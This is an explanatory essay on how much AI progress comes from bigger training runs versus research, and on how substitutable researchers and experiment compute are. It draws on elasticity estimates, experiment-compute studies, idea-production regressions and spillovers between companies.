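Bigger training runs account for most of the improvement in the best AI models since 2022. Research contributes separately by making each run more efficient, but nobody has established how much of that gain comes from researchers and how much from the computing power they use for experiments. Measured research effort depends heavily on the answer. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's research effort grew about threefold if people and chips can't replace each other at all, and about tenfold if they can replace each other perfectly.

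### Bigger training runs or better methods?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts: the contribution of training compute, that of methods the whole field had learned by the release date, that of techniques particular to the developer, and a remainder they attributed to the individual model.

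By their estimate, ten times as much training compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. Compute explained 77 percent of the performance of the best early model in the data and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. Shared methods improved enough that a developer in late 2024 could reach a given score with 7.5 times less compute than in early 2023. But the training compute of the top models in the data grew by a factor of nearly 5,000.

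That factor is probably too high for the true frontier. The best early model in the comparison is Meta's Llama 70B, so the data apparently leave out GPT-4, a much larger model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Mertens and colleagues also calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which misses most reinforcement learning. Still, 5,000 is so much larger than 7.5 that compute would very likely remain the larger factor after any correction.

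A developer can increase training compute just by buying chips, but explaining the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency requires looking at the inputs to research.

### Combining people and chips

Economists often combine two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

E = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

elasticity of substitution = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

Here E is research effort, K is research compute and L is research labor, each as a multiple of its starting level. The weight a is compute's initial share of research spending, assuming the company chose the cheapest mix of compute and labor.

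The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is zero if every researcher needs a fixed number of chips. It is high if researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully, or if a lab with few researchers can use more chips to test every idea instead of only the promising ones. Economists call inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

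OpenAI's fleet grew 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.7-fold a year, its staff grew 2.9-fold in the same time. With equal weights (a = 0.5), the formula gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | r | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no replacement possible) | −∞ | 2.9-fold |
| 0.5 | −1 | 5.0-fold |
| 1 | 0 (as a limit) | 7.0-fold |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.5-fold |
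| Infinite (perfect replacement) | 1 | 10-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, the calculation is 1 ÷ (0.5/17 + 0.5/2.9) ≈ 5.0. These figures use the whole fleet and all staff as proxies for research compute and researchers, and both probably grew faster than what they stand in for. The result also depends on compute's starting share of research spending. If that share was 70 percent, effort grew tenfold at an elasticity of 1 instead of sevenfold.

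When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on effort. At 0.5 with equal weights, effort can't grow more than twice as much as labor, however many chips the company buys. Fixed compute likewise limits the gains from adding labor, which is why the elasticity matters in forecasts about AI systems that do AI research. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers r = −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold (with equal weights, the exact ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32).

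Davidson later accepted the objection that the ratio of labor to compute in AI research has historically varied by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. He took this as a reason to think that r is above −0.2 in the simple version of the formula. But he found the objection weaker if the second input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because that number has varied much less than raw compute.

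### What companies' purchases suggest

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* contains the only direct estimate of the elasticity for leading AI developers. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. Suppose pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If a company always chooses the cheapest mix, it will use four times as much compute per employee at an elasticity of 2, but only 1.4 times as much at 0.5. Its spending on compute relative to pay will double at an elasticity of 2 and fall by about 30 percent at 0.5. So the elasticity can be read from the slope of this equation:

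ln(compute ÷ staff) = constant + elasticity × ln(pay ÷ price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu took staff headcounts from PitchBook, a business database. Their pay data came from the financial accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where those existed, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They estimated compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

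Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means compute and labor are strong substitutes.

But larger models may need larger experiments. If so, the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the latest models, and each one costs the price of a unit of compute multiplied by the size of the largest run. If compute halves in price while the largest run becomes ten times as big, each experiment costs five times as much. On this view, these experiments were getting more expensive, and the companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do when they have no good replacement. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is close enough to zero to be consistent with no substitution.

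Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 is below 1, so with that change in prices, compute and labor are mild complements even in the raw-compute version. The finding that the two are strong substitutes therefore depends on how one prices chips.

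The result for near-frontier experiments has a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the excellent statistical fit is partly automatic. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. It probably changed at OpenAI in 2025, after their data end, when research spending rose while GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

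The method also assumes that companies could buy the mix of inputs they wanted. A developer that is waiting for a data center, or that can't find enough people to hire, will have a different mix for reasons unrelated to substitution. Because the estimates use data on what companies bought but not on how much their models improved, they can't show that either input caused progress.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, now call the findings inconclusive. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) modeled how AI could replace human researchers. The paper left out experiment compute but noted that this compute could be a strong complement to labor.

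### How large does an experiment have to be?

The two estimates disagree because they make opposite assumptions about the size of experiments. If experiments can stay small while models grow, raw compute is the right input. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked for evidence by listing 36 pretraining improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used, finding the paper that introduced each one, and adding up the compute for the experiments it described.

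Many of the experiments used very little compute by current standards. Researchers used about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips for the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. A single H100 running at 35 percent of its peak speed could do that in about 32 hours, for roughly $65 at $2 an hour. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to get the same mathematical result. Researchers could have developed about half of all the improvements with no more than eight H100s.

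However, compute for the rest grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Part of this growth may be habit, since researchers with more chips tend to use them. Barnett notes that they could probably have managed with less.

His totals also understate what the research used. They leave out failed experiments, which rarely appear in papers, and later work to check that an idea still helps in larger models. They also leave out everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept secret, which could include much larger experiments.

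Barnett's growth rate is still a useful middle case between experiments of constant size and experiments that grow as fast as the largest models. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The table divides the growth in OpenAI's fleet by two years of growth in experiment size, then combines the result with 2.9-fold staff growth.

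| Growth in the size of an experiment | Growth in the number of experiments | Effort, elasticity 0 | Effort, elasticity 1 | Effort, perfect replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17-fold | 2.9-fold | 7.0-fold | 10-fold |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 4.5-fold a year | 0.8-fold | 0.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |

In the middle row, experiments and staff grew at almost the same rate, so the elasticity hardly matters. In the bottom row, OpenAI could run fewer full-sized experiments at the end of 2025 than two years earlier, despite having 17 times as much computing power. The size of an experiment can therefore matter more than the elasticity, which has been the subject of most of the debate.

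The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Researchers test most ideas on small models and extrapolate, and OpenAI's own largest run probably didn't grow 4.5-fold every year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms let a team test an idea on a model as good as last year's with less compute. They don't reduce the compute needed to test ideas on this year's largest model, because developers use the efficiency gains to make that model better rather than to train it with less compute.

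### Gains that appear only in large models

Small experiments are a poor guide to an idea's value if that value depends on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without well-known improvements. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), that pretraining had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues had found little sign that the gains depended on scale.

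In small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for very little of that total. The improvements they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold, and they estimated that other improvements described in the literature gave a further gain of less than tenfold.

The results changed when they varied the size of the models. The LSTM, an older design, needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, their results imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Switching to an early form of the transformer accounts for 352-fold of this, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, accounts for another 3.7-fold. Because gains multiply, it is fairest to compare their logarithms, and by that measure the two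 changes make up 88 percent of the total.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error when extrapolated to models of that size. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference in slopes by a quarter. They didn't test improvements in training data, and their study covers only the period before reasoning models.

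If this is right, much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress came from using two old ideas in ever larger models. Even a developer that did no research after 2022 would have increased its models' advantage over LSTMs by buying more chips. An economist who attributed that increase to researchers would overestimate their contribution.

Gundlach and colleagues also argue that researchers with little compute may overlook the best ideas, because those ideas look modest in small models. This is a good argument that compute limits discovery, but the transformer is a counterexample. Of everything they tested, it depends most on scale, yet its inventors used eight chips to show that it worked. Showing how well it worked in large models took far more compute, and Barnett's totals leave out that kind of follow-up.

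### What could settle the question

An experiment inside a company would provide better evidence than any of these studies. Ho and Whitfill called for such work in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, arguing that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. A company could give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive and suggest replacing some of the human labor with AI agents.

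Their cheapest proposal is a survey asking managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No leading developer appears to have published answers.

The answers might not be precise enough to help. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the researchers raises effort by 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41 percent at 1 and by 46 percent at 2. Few managers could distinguish between these increases. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the possibilities much better, since effort would then rise by a factor of 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 at the same three elasticities. But no manager has experienced such a change. Asking about doubling both inputs would show how quickly progress responds to effort, which the other answers can't show alone.

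### When inputs and progress rise together

Economists usually estimate the effect of research from past data on inputs and outputs. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used several versions of this approach in *Estimating Idea Production* to measure the return to research in software, the long-run percentage growth in efficiency that comes with each 1 percent growth in the input.

Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured input by the number of tests developers ran each day, which counts experiments rather than people. Tests grew 23 percent a year and efficiency grew 55 percent. Dividing efficiency growth by test growth gives a return of about 2.4, but a more careful statistical model gave 0.83. The simple division was therefore too high by a factor of about three, even with their best data.

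Much less data was available for AI. The input was the number of distinct authors who had published on a subject, and the output was a single long-run rate of progress. The estimated return was 1.4 for computer vision (90 percent interval 0.8 to 2.4) and 1.6 for reinforcement learning (0.5 to 3.7). Authors also had more compute every year, which probably produced some of the progress attributed here to people.

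It is very hard to separate causes that rise together. Erdil and colleagues showed how serious this can be with the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the whole US economy. Research input and productivity had a correlation of 0.974 over 67 years. The effective number of observations for separating the effect of research from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find is:

67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3

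The data contained too little information to rule out that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. Research may still have had an effect, but two quantities rising together is weak evidence that one causes the other. The same problem applies to any attempt to separate the effects of compute and staff at AI companies, which increased both together and over fewer years.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid separating the inputs by averaging the growth of all of them, weighted by spending. They assume that staff and experiment compute at the leading developers both grew about threefold a year, so the weights make no difference. Efficiency also improved about threefold a year by the estimate they use, which gives a return of ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

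This result depends on the estimate of progress. The return is 2.1 if efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is a higher estimate, and 0.4 if it improved 1.5-fold a year, the rate for small models. The estimate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of growing models improves by about 63 percent a year compared with the LSTM, and not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

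Progress can also increase inputs, as when ChatGPT attracted money and people to AI. If spending and hiring rise because a field already looks promising, a regression may overestimate their effect by including gains that would have come anyway.

### Ideas spread between companies

A company's models also improve because of research that other companies pay for. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed with their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

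Ideas also spread through gossip and people who change jobs. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that a developer could match a competitor's better model with several times less compute by training on that model's output. Epoch doubts that copying of any kind makes up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute, partly because the leaders copy too.

Suppose ten developers each make 100 discoveries a year, all different, and each learns half of what the others find. Every developer has 550 new discoveries to use, 100 of its own and 450 from the other nine. If one developer doubles its research, its total rises 18 percent, to 650. If all ten double theirs, each developer's total doubles to 1,100. An economist who studied a single company would conclude that research effort had little effect, although progress across the field was proportional to it.

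It is unclear how widely algorithmic improvements spread between developers. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in how efficiently developers used compute, and estimated that one was 61 times as efficient as small developers. This suggests that some valuable techniques don't spread, though training on a stronger model's output could explain part of the difference. For the smallest models able to reach a modest score, they found that shared and company-specific methods had contributed about equally to the fall in compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats algorithmic improvements as benefiting everyone, but acknowledges that companies may keep some of them secret.

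Secrecy can also make research look less productive than it is. If the ten developers learned only a quarter of each other's discoveries, each would have 325 a year instead of 550. Progress at every company would slow by about 40 percent, even though the number of people, chips and discoveries stayed the same. Anyone comparing a company's progress with its own spending would probably conclude that ideas had become harder to find.
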